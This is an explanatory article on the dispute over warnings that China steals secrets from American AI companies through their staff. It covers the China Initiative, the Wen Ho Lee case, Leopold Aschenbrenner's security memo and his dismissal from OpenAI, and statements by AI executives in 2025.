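# The controversy over warnings of Chinese espionage at AI companies

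## What the warnings are about, and why the charge of racism arose

Since 2024, researchers, executives and senators in the United States have warned that the Chinese government is stealing secrets from American artificial intelligence companies, or easily could, through people who work there. The warnings mostly concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Chinese-born researchers do much of the work at such companies. Some of them take the warnings as accusations of disloyalty, and critics have called some of the warnings racist. The people who issue the warnings reply that the theft is real and that silence about it is dangerous.

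### What there is to steal

An AI company holds two things that a rival state would want. One is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes vast amounts of computing, but copying them takes almost none, and whoever copies them has the model. The other is the company's algorithmic secrets, its unpublished methods for building better or cheaper models. Such a secret might be a way of arranging the arithmetic so that training needs half as many chips, or the knowledge that an obvious approach fails.

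Weights are a large file. A company can keep them on a few machines, limit who may read them, cap the speed at which data leaves the network and set an alarm for large transfers. An idea is much harder to guard. Dozens of people may need to know a method to use it, and some methods can be explained in a sentence. Someone who understands a method can describe it over dinner or write it out from memory in a new job, and no computer log will record the loss. The law gives limited help because engineers are allowed to take their general skills to a new employer, and it is often hard to distinguish those skills from trade secrets.

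### How a state can use a company's staff

An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, who takes or passes on secrets, willingly or under pressure. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes several ways insiders do this. Some employees resign and take files to their next job. Others stay for years and pass on information during that time. A few give someone else access.

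China has long recruited such people openly. In 2008 it launched the Thousand Talents Program, which offered scientists abroad rewards for bringing their research to China. Tromblay cites a 2019 *New York Times* report that 600 recruits worked for US companies. They included Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, and Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked at Coca-Cola. Juries later convicted both of economic espionage, the federal crime of stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. But joining a Chinese programme was not in itself a crime, and Tromblay calls the movement of talent legitimate and even beneficial. When American investigators began to take an interest, China took the list of members off the internet and started a successor programme aimed at, among others, senior staff of well-known foreign companies.

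Money can be used to recruit people of any background. *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites it linked to China. Prosecutors said the sites posed as consulting companies and offered paid research work to reach people with national security expertise.

Pressure on relatives ties suspicion to origin more than any other method, because a government can put the most pressure on families within its reach. The best-documented example did not involve stealing technology. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, Olsen (2022) described Operation Fox Hunt, a Chinese campaign to force certain Chinese nationals to return home. According to the indictment, the operatives threatened one man's daughter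 over social media and flew his elderly father to the United States to warn him that the family would suffer if he stayed. The case makes it plausible, but does not establish, that Beijing would pressure an engineer for secrets in the same way. People who issue warnings also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which, in Tromblay's summary, obliges all Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work.

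Two other routes need no insider. One is hacking from outside, as in Operation Aurora, an attack that Google disclosed in 2010, in which hackers took portions of its source code. A Google employee had unwittingly let them in by clicking a link in a message. Even so, Tromblay notes a Reuters report that Google was also looking into whether people in its China office had helped. The other route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anyone who can put enough questions to the stronger model can try it. The result imitates the stronger model's behavior but doesn't include its weights or the methods behind them.

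A Chinese model that suddenly catches up with an American one is poor evidence of spies, because hacking, distillation, published papers or good research in China could also explain it.

### Who works in American AI

The figure cited most often in this argument is that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States are Chinese and 37% are American. It comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo sampled researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers that year, about a quarter of those submitted. MacroPolo treats these researchers as "top-tier", meaning roughly the top 20% of the field, and assigns each one to the country of their first university degree.

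Because people are classified by where they took their bachelor's degree, a woman who grew up in Shanghai and studied at Berkeley counts as American, while a man who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese even if he has since become a US citizen. The 38% is therefore not the share who are Chinese citizens or, strictly, the share born in China. It also covers universities as well as companies, so it is at best a rough guide to the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

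In the 2019 sample, researchers with Chinese first degrees made up 27% of those at US institutions and Americans 31%, a combined 58% that had risen to 75% three years later. The newest follow-up, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions. Six years on, 87 were still at US institutions, 41 of them in companies, and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Researchers who make such moves take a good deal of knowledge to China without stealing anything.

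These numbers explain much of the offence the warnings cause. In a lab of 1,000 researchers with MacroPolo's proportions, 380 would be of Chinese origin. If ten researchers passed secrets to Beijing, and even if all ten were of Chinese origin, a manager who distrusted every colleague of Chinese origin would distrust 370 innocent people along with the ten spies. (The figure of ten is hypothetical, as nobody has published a real number.) A warning that "there are Chinese spies in the labs" names nobody, so it exposes all 380 to their colleagues' suspicion.

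None of this makes the warnings false. Employers can take some measures against insiders, known as personnel security, without considering where anyone was born, such as limiting access to information, logging who copies it, and flagging odd behaviour. The problem arises with vetting, which means checking a person's background and ties before or during employment. A counterintelligence officer would want to know about ties to China, such as parents in Chengdu or a degree from Tsinghua, but such ties are also ordinary for a Chinese-born engineer.

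### Wen Ho Lee

Chinese Americans had seen such suspicion lead to serious mistakes before the warnings about AI companies. Wen Ho Lee, born in Taiwan and a US citizen since 1974, wrote computer simulations of nuclear explosions at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In the 1990s American officials learned that China had details of the W-88, a modern US warhead, and the FBI came to focus on Lee. Los Alamos fired him in March 1999. FBI investigators soon worked out that China's information must have come from a stage of production after Los Alamos, but they kept investigating Lee and found that he had copied weapons data onto tapes.

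In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. He spent 278 days in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, apologised to him and said that the officials behind the case had "embarrassed our entire nation".

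Parker also said that Lee's offence was serious and that 278 days was not an unjust term for it. Janet Reno, the attorney general, and Louis Freeh, the FBI director, stood by the prosecution. Democracy Now! reported that they told the Senate they would probably have won at trial and had settled for fear of exposing secrets. But the government never proved that Lee had spied for China, the accusation that had made him notorious. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him $1.6 million to settle his suit over the leaking of his name.

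### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department announced the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. The case for it was not hard to make. Demers (2018), the official in charge, called the threat a priority for the department in his Senate testimony, *China's Non-Traditional Espionage Against the United States*. The convictions of You and Zheng came out of cases from these years.

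The department never defined what made a case part of the Initiative, so the usual count comes from journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, who found 77 cases in December 2021. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. Many of the others were about whether a scientist had declared a Chinese post or grant on a form. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the people and institutions charged had been convicted. That share is low partly because it counts as unconvicted those still awaiting trial and those in China, beyond the reach of US courts.

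The failed prosecutions did the most damage. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a jury could not agree on a verdict. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after arresting him.

John C. Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, criticised the programme before a House committee on China in June 2026. In *Testimony of John C. Yang*, Yang (2026) accepts that Chinese espionage is a serious and legitimate concern but objects to how the department pursued it. He says that in 2020 its national security chief told all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring China cases, with no apparent reason to think every district had one. Prosecutors drifted from pursuing people who acted for the Chinese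 government to pursuing people with some "nexus to China". He compares this with the Lee case and that of Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist. In 2014 agents accused Chen of lying because she had said she last saw a former classmate in 2011, when it was 2012. Prosecutors dropped all the charges, but her employer still moved to fire her.

The Initiative's defenders attribute this to China recruiting mostly among people of Chinese descent, rather than to bias. ADN America, a partisan right-wing outlet, summarised their view that people of Chinese ethnicity carry out the overwhelming majority of China's espionage, and quoted one defender calling the Initiative "a damn good thing". Even if they are right about who does the spying, ethnicity could still be a bad guide to whom to investigate. As in the example of the imaginary lab, most spies for China may be Chinese while hardly any Chinese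 researchers are spies.

Better evidence comes from case outcomes. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim 2018), a *Cardozo Law Review* study that predates the Initiative, examined federal prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act and inferred each defendant's background from their name. The share of defendants identified as Chinese rose from 17% between 1997 and 2009 to 52% afterwards. The rise alone doesn't establish bias, since Chinese theft may also have risen, and Kim allows that bias may not be the whole explanation. But defendants of Asian descent were also twice as likely as others to be acquitted, have every charge dropped, or plead guilty only to a false statement and get probation. If prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, their cases against both groups should have failed at about the same rate. Names are a crude measure of ancestry, but this difference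 remains the strongest sign in the record that prosecutors accepted weaker evidence against some defendants.

Olsen ended the programme on 23 February 2022. He did not concede bias, and he said that genuine national security concerns had driven the department's work. But he said that grouping cases under the name of one country had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to those cases, and that the prosecutions of academics were frightening off scientists whom the United States wanted. He also noted that the Chinese government preys on the same communities that had stopped trusting the department. From then on, his division would supervise academic cases itself and consider the evidence of intent and whether a civil penalty would be enough.

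In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that would have required the Justice Department to restore the China Initiative's policies, which Representative Tom Cole, a Republican, defended as necessary against Chinese technology theft. Lawmakers removed the wording before final passage after a campaign by members of Congress and 82 outside groups, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Even so, enforcement seems to have picked up. Seth (2026), in *China Initiative 2.0*, quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, on a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not yet led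 to charges.

The warnings about AI companies belong to the same years. The main episodes are these:

- **March 2024:** Prosecutors charge Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo criticising its security.
- **2025:** AI executives warn in public about stolen algorithmic secrets, and Chinese-born researchers respond.
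- **April 2026:** Senators send letters about Chinese espionage and the vetting of AI companies' staff.
- **October 2026:** Jacob Coxon claims that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same month the authorities arrest an OpenAI engineer.

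## Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo at OpenAI and his dismissal

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new superalignment team, which was studying how people could steer AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. While there, he wrote a memo on how easily foreign actors could steal the company's secrets. According to Aschenbrenner, someone in human resources told him that it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

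Only Aschenbrenner has described these events in any detail. The main source is *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview of more than four hours that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in June 2024. Patel introduced him as a friend. On the same day, Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which accused AI companies of neglecting security. He was also launching an investment firm based on his forecasts. He therefore had an interest in appearing to have seen the danger early. But he also volunteered some unflattering details, and he distinguished between several things that later accounts confused.

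### The memo and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner said he wrote the internal memo in 2023. He considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He gave the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers. He said most of them found it helpful.

A few weeks later OpenAI had what Aschenbrenner called a major security incident, which he did not describe. It prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days, he said, he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him for doing so. He had the impression that the board had "hassled leadership about security".

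HR then gave Aschenbrenner a formal warning, which he said was for sharing the memo with the board. He said one person in HR told him that it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and that it was "unconstructive". He did not explain whether "unconstructive" referred to the worry, the memo or his decision to send it. He conceded that he "probably wasn't" at his most diplomatic and could have been more politically savvy.

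By Aschenbrenner's account, managers thanked him for the memo, and OpenAI gave him a warning over it only after it reached the board.

The quarrel stemmed from a disagreement about urgency. Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything the human brain can do, by about 2027. He also thought a company would need years to make its weights safe from a determined state. He conceded that the theft of the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would hardly matter, but he worried about the theft of future models and the unpublished methods for building them. He said managers used to tell him that security was "our number one priority", but did not prioritize it when that would have required serious resources. A manager who thought AGI was further off could have agreed with much of the memo and still seen no need to hurry.

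### The staff letter and the dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. While he was out, nearly all employees signed a letter calling for his return. Aschenbrenner did not, despite what he described as pressure to sign. He thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. He thought the two most senior people who also refused were Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike, both of whom had left OpenAI by the time he spoke to Patel.

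He gave no date for the HR warning, so it is unclear whether it came before or after this crisis. If it came before, he had complained about the company's leaders to the directors who later fired Altman, and those leaders could easily have seen him as being on the directors' side.

OpenAI promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before it fired him. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist, supported the promotion in writing and called him "amazing". In the spring of 2024, the company called him in to talk to a lawyer, and the conversation quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, on how much security AGI would need, and on whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. None of the questions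 he listed was about China. OpenAI's investigators talked to a couple of his colleagues and went through his files and messages, and the company fired him.

OpenAI told its employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, published by the technology news site The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. Aschenbrenner said that he and others had to press the company to find out what the leak was. It turned out to be a 2023 planning document in which he had collected ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had shown it to three researchers outside the company for comment.

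He said in his defence that staff shared safety ideas with outsiders in this way all the time. He had checked the document first and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still contained a link to internal slides, which outsiders could not open. When he asked what confidential information he had shared, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year horizon, which implied much the same date.

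That reply is good but incomplete. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* explained in June 2024 that the company had publicly said it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years. A target for solving a research problem is not quite a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and an employer could consider the forecast confidential while advertising the target. Still, if the document was as he described it, this was a small mistake to be fired for, and Patel called the case "pretty thin".

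Another reason OpenAI gave for firing Aschenbrenner was that he had been unforthcoming, because at first he could not remember whom he had sent the document to. He replied that the document was more than six months old and that he had shared it openly from his work account. The company also objected to his talking to outside researchers, including one at a think tank, about his belief that AGI would end up as a government project.

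OpenAI fired a second researcher for alleged leaking at the same time. Silicon UK, which named him as Pavel Izmailov, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what information the two men had allegedly leaked. A genuine leak inquiry would explain two dismissals more easily than a search for a pretext to fire Aschenbrenner, although the company could have had both purposes.

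Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that "this is a firing and not a warning" because of the memo. Patel asked whether that meant his sending it to the board, and he answered that it meant the warning he had received for it. Patel later began to treat the memo as part of the alleged leak, and Aschenbrenner corrected him, as the leak allegation concerned only the planning document.

On this account, without the planning document the investigators would have had little to accuse him of in April, and without the earlier warning he would only have been reprimanded. Many employers punish someone more severely after an earlier warning, which is generally legitimate. But if HR was wrong to punish him for telling directors about a security problem, he would not have been fired without that mistake.

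Aschenbrenner's first shares were close to vesting when OpenAI dismissed him. The company offered him the equity anyway, worth almost a million dollars, if he signed an agreement, but he refused. When Patel suggested that a colleague who had signed could not have given such an interview, Aschenbrenner said "quite possibly not".

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment in June 2024. It commented a month later in a New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted in full as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised while he was there, "and this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work,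 including "his characterizations of our security, notably this incident". The incident was a break-in that the Times had just revealed, which she said the company had "addressed and shared" with its board before he joined.

Her statement did not address the remark about racism or the HR warning, including whether the warning had counted against him in April. Her denial is consistent with his account if she meant only that his concerns themselves did not lead to his departure. OpenAI may have fired him for the planning document and treated the warning as an aggravating factor, while regarding the warning as punishment for going to the board rather than for the concerns. If she meant that the memo had no part in the decision, her denial contradicts what he says the company told him.

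Neither side has since changed its position. In her Fortune profile *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Sharon Goldman (2025) could only repeat OpenAI's earlier statement, and Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

### The 2023 intrusion

According to the Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not go to the FBI because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state. Two anonymous sources gave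 the Times this account.

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on a recent podcast. But in the interview, he said he wrote the memo while working at OpenAI, a few weeks before the "major security incident". If OpenAI is right that it had dealt with the intrusion before he joined, the intrusion cannot be the incident he meant.

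In the interview transcript, Patel at first linked the words "major security incident" to an item, then added a footnote clarifying that this was not the incident Aschenbrenner was referring to. Patel did not identify the item or the real incident, so the correction does not settle whether the Times was right. It does show that at least one attempt to match the phrase to an event had already failed.

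Most likely, Aschenbrenner went to the board over another serious incident at OpenAI in 2023 that nobody has publicly described. If so, Bourgeois rebutted a claim he had not made. The alternative is that the Times identified the breach correctly, and either Aschenbrenner or OpenAI has the order of events wrong.

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter version of the same article, omitted Bourgeois's sentence about the date and the detail that executives had informed the board. Its readers therefore had no chance to notice the difficulty. Fortune (2024) stated that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, although by his own account he had written it before the incident that alarmed him.

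Even if the intrusion had nothing to do with the memo, it supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. If a lone hacker could read employees' discussions of new methods, a state intelligence service could presumably have read them too, and such discussions are a likely place to find algorithmic secrets. But the hack came from outside, so it shows that OpenAI's systems were weak and gives no reason to suspect its staff.

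Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. He said of hiring from abroad that OpenAI needed the best minds, and added, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out." The reporters pointed out that federal and California law forbids the company to turn people away because of their nationality.

### What the HR employee may have meant

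Neither the memo nor the HR warning is public. Aschenbrenner has given the only account of the conversation in which he says someone called his worry racist.

Taken literally, his sentence means that the person in HR considered any concern about Chinese state espionage racist. That position would be hard to defend, since American juries had already convicted insiders of stealing trade secrets for China's benefit, and it would leave a company unable to discuss one of the main threats to it. Even if the HR employee held that view, OpenAI in general does not seem to have shared it. Most of the managers who read the memo called it helpful, according to Aschenbrenner, and the company's head of security later spoke openly about the risks of international hiring.

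Another possibility is that the objection was to his wording. "The Chinese government will try to recruit our people" is about a government, but a worried writer can slide within a paragraph to "we should keep an eye on our Chinese people", which is about colleagues. HR staff would have good reason to react to the second, because the company is bound by the law on nationality. His admission about diplomacy fits this reading, as do the accounts of people who spoke to Goldman. One current OpenAI researcher remembered him as "astringent" in meetings and alarmingly willing to anger his superiors, and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, saw a more attractive side of the same trait when Aschenbrenner took it on himself to push forward Aaronson's stalled proposal for marking text written by ChatGPT.

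None of these people told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had spoken badly of Chinese colleagues. The closest public text to the memo is *Situational Awareness*. In it he wrote about the CCP constantly and in lurid terms, but did not ask companies to treat Chinese-born staff differently from others. He published it for a public audience after his dismissal, so it is only a rough guide to what he had written for colleagues the year before.

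The evidence best supports a third explanation, that the quarrel was about authority. Aschenbrenner himself says he was warned for sending the memo to the board. Managers had read the same text without complaint and became angry when directors began to ask them questions. Patel raised the company's obvious defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but he found it odd for HR to treat directors as adversaries when a board exists to check whether the company is fulfilling its mission. Plenty of companies expect staff to go through their managers, but it is harder to see why a company whose leaders said they were building one of the most powerful technologies in history should punish an employee for telling a director that the technology was easy to steal.

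This explains the warning better than it explains the remark. An HR employee reprimanding him for bypassing his managers may have added the accusation of racism because they believed it, because of something he had said, or because it was a convenient way to put him in the wrong. The text of the warning would help clarify the remark's role. If it mentions only the board, the remark was a side comment in a dispute about procedure. If it cites the memo's language about China, OpenAI disciplined him at least partly for what he wrote, and whether that was fair would depend on his exact words.

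### How the story changed in the retelling

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, summarised the interview as soon as it came out. It kept the HR warning separate from the alleged leak and left out the remark about racism. Futurism, a technology news site, gave the remark prominence, reporting that HR had deemed the memo itself "racist" and that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for this reason. But he had told Patel that one person called the worry racist and that the warning was for going to the board. Futurism also mentioned the alleged leak, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had fired him for writing about Chinese spies.

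Commenters in AI safety circles, where many people already distrusted OpenAI's management, treated the HR remark as absurd and the dismissal as retaliation against a whistleblower, though they acknowledged that they had heard only one side. They were angry mostly about the board, arguing that directors who could not hear from employees could not supervise the company, whatever one thought of China. Those who mentioned race dismissed the accusation of racism, and hardly anyone discussed how a Chinese-born engineer at OpenAI might have read the memo.

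Goldman's later profile added details about Aschenbrenner's character but no evidence about his dismissal. She reported that several researchers said he had told Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, at a holiday party how many specialised chips OpenAI had for training AI models. Two people told her they had overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Goldman noted that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal. If it did happen, it was the kind of careless disclosure he would soon warn the industry about. Some of his former colleagues also suspected that he had been preparing his investment fund while still at OpenAI, since it appeared only two months after he left. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in people believing his forecasts, but he wrote the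 memo well before he had any investors.

### What *Situational Awareness* proposed for staff

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* describes what he wanted AI companies to do about their own employees, though the memo may not have contained the same ideas. He claimed that thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking, silo'ing, controls". (Siloing means giving each person only the information they need.) He wrote that a spy could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows", and that a Chinese company could offer someone $100 million to bring the secrets over in their head.

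Aschenbrenner gave little evidence for how often such espionage happened. He cited the arrest of a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, and guessed that the case was "probably just the tip of the iceberg". He also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believed that China was already getting nightly downloads of everything the American companies did, but Andreessen had called this "my own assumption". Aschenbrenner wrote that intelligence services seduce and threaten employees on a large scale, though less publicly than they hack computers. In the interview he said of China, "They threaten people's families," but did not name a case. He also did not discuss what such threats would mean at work for an engineer with parents in China.

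Aschenbrenner proposed security measures in two stages. For the present, he wanted AI companies to match the precautions of secretive trading firms, which keep their secrets for years even though people in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage. He thought that only dozens of people at any one AI company needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, though many more had to know the general idea. A company could "vet, silo, and intensively monitor" those dozens. He admitted that this might slow research, perhaps by 10%, and said that no company would want to accept the slowdown alone while its rivals carried on as before. But he thought the country as a whole would gain, because 90% of the speed with the secrets safe was better than full speed with everything stolen.

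The second stage would come when China made AI its top intelligence priority, and he thought the companies would then need the government's help. All researchers would work in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling classified information. They would need security clearances, after what he called extreme vetting, followed by regular integrity tests and constant monitoring. Running any code would require approval from several people. Staff would also have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and the government could threaten leakers with prison. These were the working conditions of a weapons laboratory. He had no clearance himself, so he presented the list as a taste of what such security would take rather than a worked-out plan.

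Little of the second stage has happened. Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions on a personal blog, found that the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had held up well, but that the political changes Aschenbrenner wanted had mostly not happened or had been reversed. Washington had loosened export controls and pursued commercial deals. Aschenbrenner also warned in the essay that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. As noted earlier, the progress Chinese companies have made since he wrote it is poor evidence of theft.

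The proposals answer the charge of racism well because they apply to everyone. American intelligence officials adopted a similar rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a huge number of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leak, on the lesson that trusted insiders could be a real threat. The NSA began to treat everyone as a possible risk, watch for unusual activity, and require two authorised people to approve any high-risk task.

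Clearances are different because somebody has to look into each person's past. The same article notes that investigators might be unable to complete background checks on a large fraction of the people a government AI project would want, since by some counts nearly half of top researchers are originally from China. That figure seems to cover researchers worldwide. MacroPolo's 38% is a better guide to those at American institutions, and the problem is still serious at that level. If fifty people at a company knew the details of a breakthrough and matched MacroPolo's proportions, nineteen would have a first degree from China, and investigators might have no reliable way to check the early lives of many of them. If the company then kept uncleared staff away from the work, most of the people it excluded would be Chinese-born, though it had accused none of them of anything.

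## AI executives' warnings in 2025 about stolen algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner no longer worked at an AI company when he published his warnings, but in 2025 people who ran such companies began to say publicly that China might be stealing their methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March that the industry had secrets worth $100 million each and that thieves might already be getting them.

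The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used stronger language a year earlier. In March 2024, he called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and imagined a modern version of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union (Fortune, 2024). He said the obvious conclusion was that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. His argument started from the premise that AGI is comparable to the atomic bomb. Andreessen has long opposed government control of AI, so he was probably mocking that premise rather than asking for nationalisation. But in August 2025, the national security website War on the Rocks (2025) quoted his Swiss cheese remark as a plain description of the leading labs.

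### What Amodei and Anthropic said

Amodei spoke in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank in New York. Espionage takes up about a minute of the long conversation in the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Michael Froman, CFR's president, asked what was in the plan Anthropic had just sent to the White House, and Amodei listed three security measures. The first was keeping export controls on advanced chips to China, which he considered the most important national security policy. The second was government testing of models for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

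The third was protection from industrial espionage, for which he said China was known. He said "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that he was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them, and they may be succeeding". He wanted more government help in defending companies.

Amodei was certain about the attempts but only suspected that some had worked. He gave no examples, and in that answer he did not mention employees. Later a lawyer in the audience asked how Anthropic dealt with the intelligence agencies. Amodei replied that the company often talked to them when it worried about a digital attack or one by "human means, insider threat". Anthropic evidently considered insiders a danger, but Amodei did not say in his $100 million remark that it had spies on its payroll.

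There is public evidence of attempts. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI staff customer support requests with malware attached. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees*, the malware would have let the group take screenshots and remove data, but OpenAI's defences blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The group tried to trick employees, as the Aurora hackers had tricked one at Google, rather than recruit them.

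Some weeks before the CFR event, Amodei had discussed theft at greater length with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, focusing mainly on model weights. He said that keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which would get better at defending computers. He said Anthropic was then at a security level, under its own safety policy, that was strong but fairly ordinary for a technology firm. The next level was meant to stop capable thieves who did not work for a state, and only the two above that were meant to stop states.

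The plan that Anthropic (2025) sent to the White House on 6 March also concentrated on whole models. Anthropic argued that a stolen model would give China the product of chips that the export controls had denied it, so a single theft could damage the whole system of controls. It asked for secure channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, security standards for computing clusters, and encryption that protects weights even while a model is running. It also asked for faster security clearances so that company staff could work with the agencies. The section on laboratory security did not propose checking employees or mention the few lines of code that Amodei would soon talk about. Most of the measures would not protect that code; for example, encrypting weights would not stop an engineer from passing on a formula from memory.

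In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP catch up. Three of his four recommendations concerned chips, chipmaking equipment, and remote access to computing power and models, and the fourth was voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. He accused Chinese labs of taking trade secrets through distillation but did not mention spies among company staff.

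Chhabra told the senators that the United States "benefits enormously" from foreign talent, "including many Chinese nationals", and that the contest was "between systems of government, not peoples". Amodei had made the same distinction to Schneider. But Anthropic's description of China elsewhere as an "adversarial nation" offended at least one of its Chinese-born researchers. The $100 million claim, whose only source is one spoken answer, appears in neither the White House plan nor the testimony.

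### Other executives

Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, became Meta's head of AI in June 2025. That month he told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that China was ahead of the United States in power generation and data and behind in chips. On algorithms, he said, "they are on par with us because of large-scale espionage". The quotation comes from *'Open Secret'*, an account of the podcast on the financial blog Zero Hedge.

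Wang offered two pieces of evidence. One was the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who by Wang's description had copied chip designs. Stolen chip designs cannot explain why Chinese algorithms are as good as American ones. The other was his claim that about a sixth of Chinese students in America hold CCP scholarships and must report what they learn to a handler or lose the money. Even if this is true, it concerns universities, which publish most of their AI research anyway.

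Six weeks earlier, Wang had explained China's success differently. In a May talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he said that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were "certainly on par" with the best American ones, although their makers had far less computing power. He credited "a lot of algorithmic advances" and a better-organised approach to data, and did not mention espionage at that point, according to the CSIS transcript, *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The two accounts are consistent if he believed that China had stolen the advances, but listeners in May could not have known that from his explanation.

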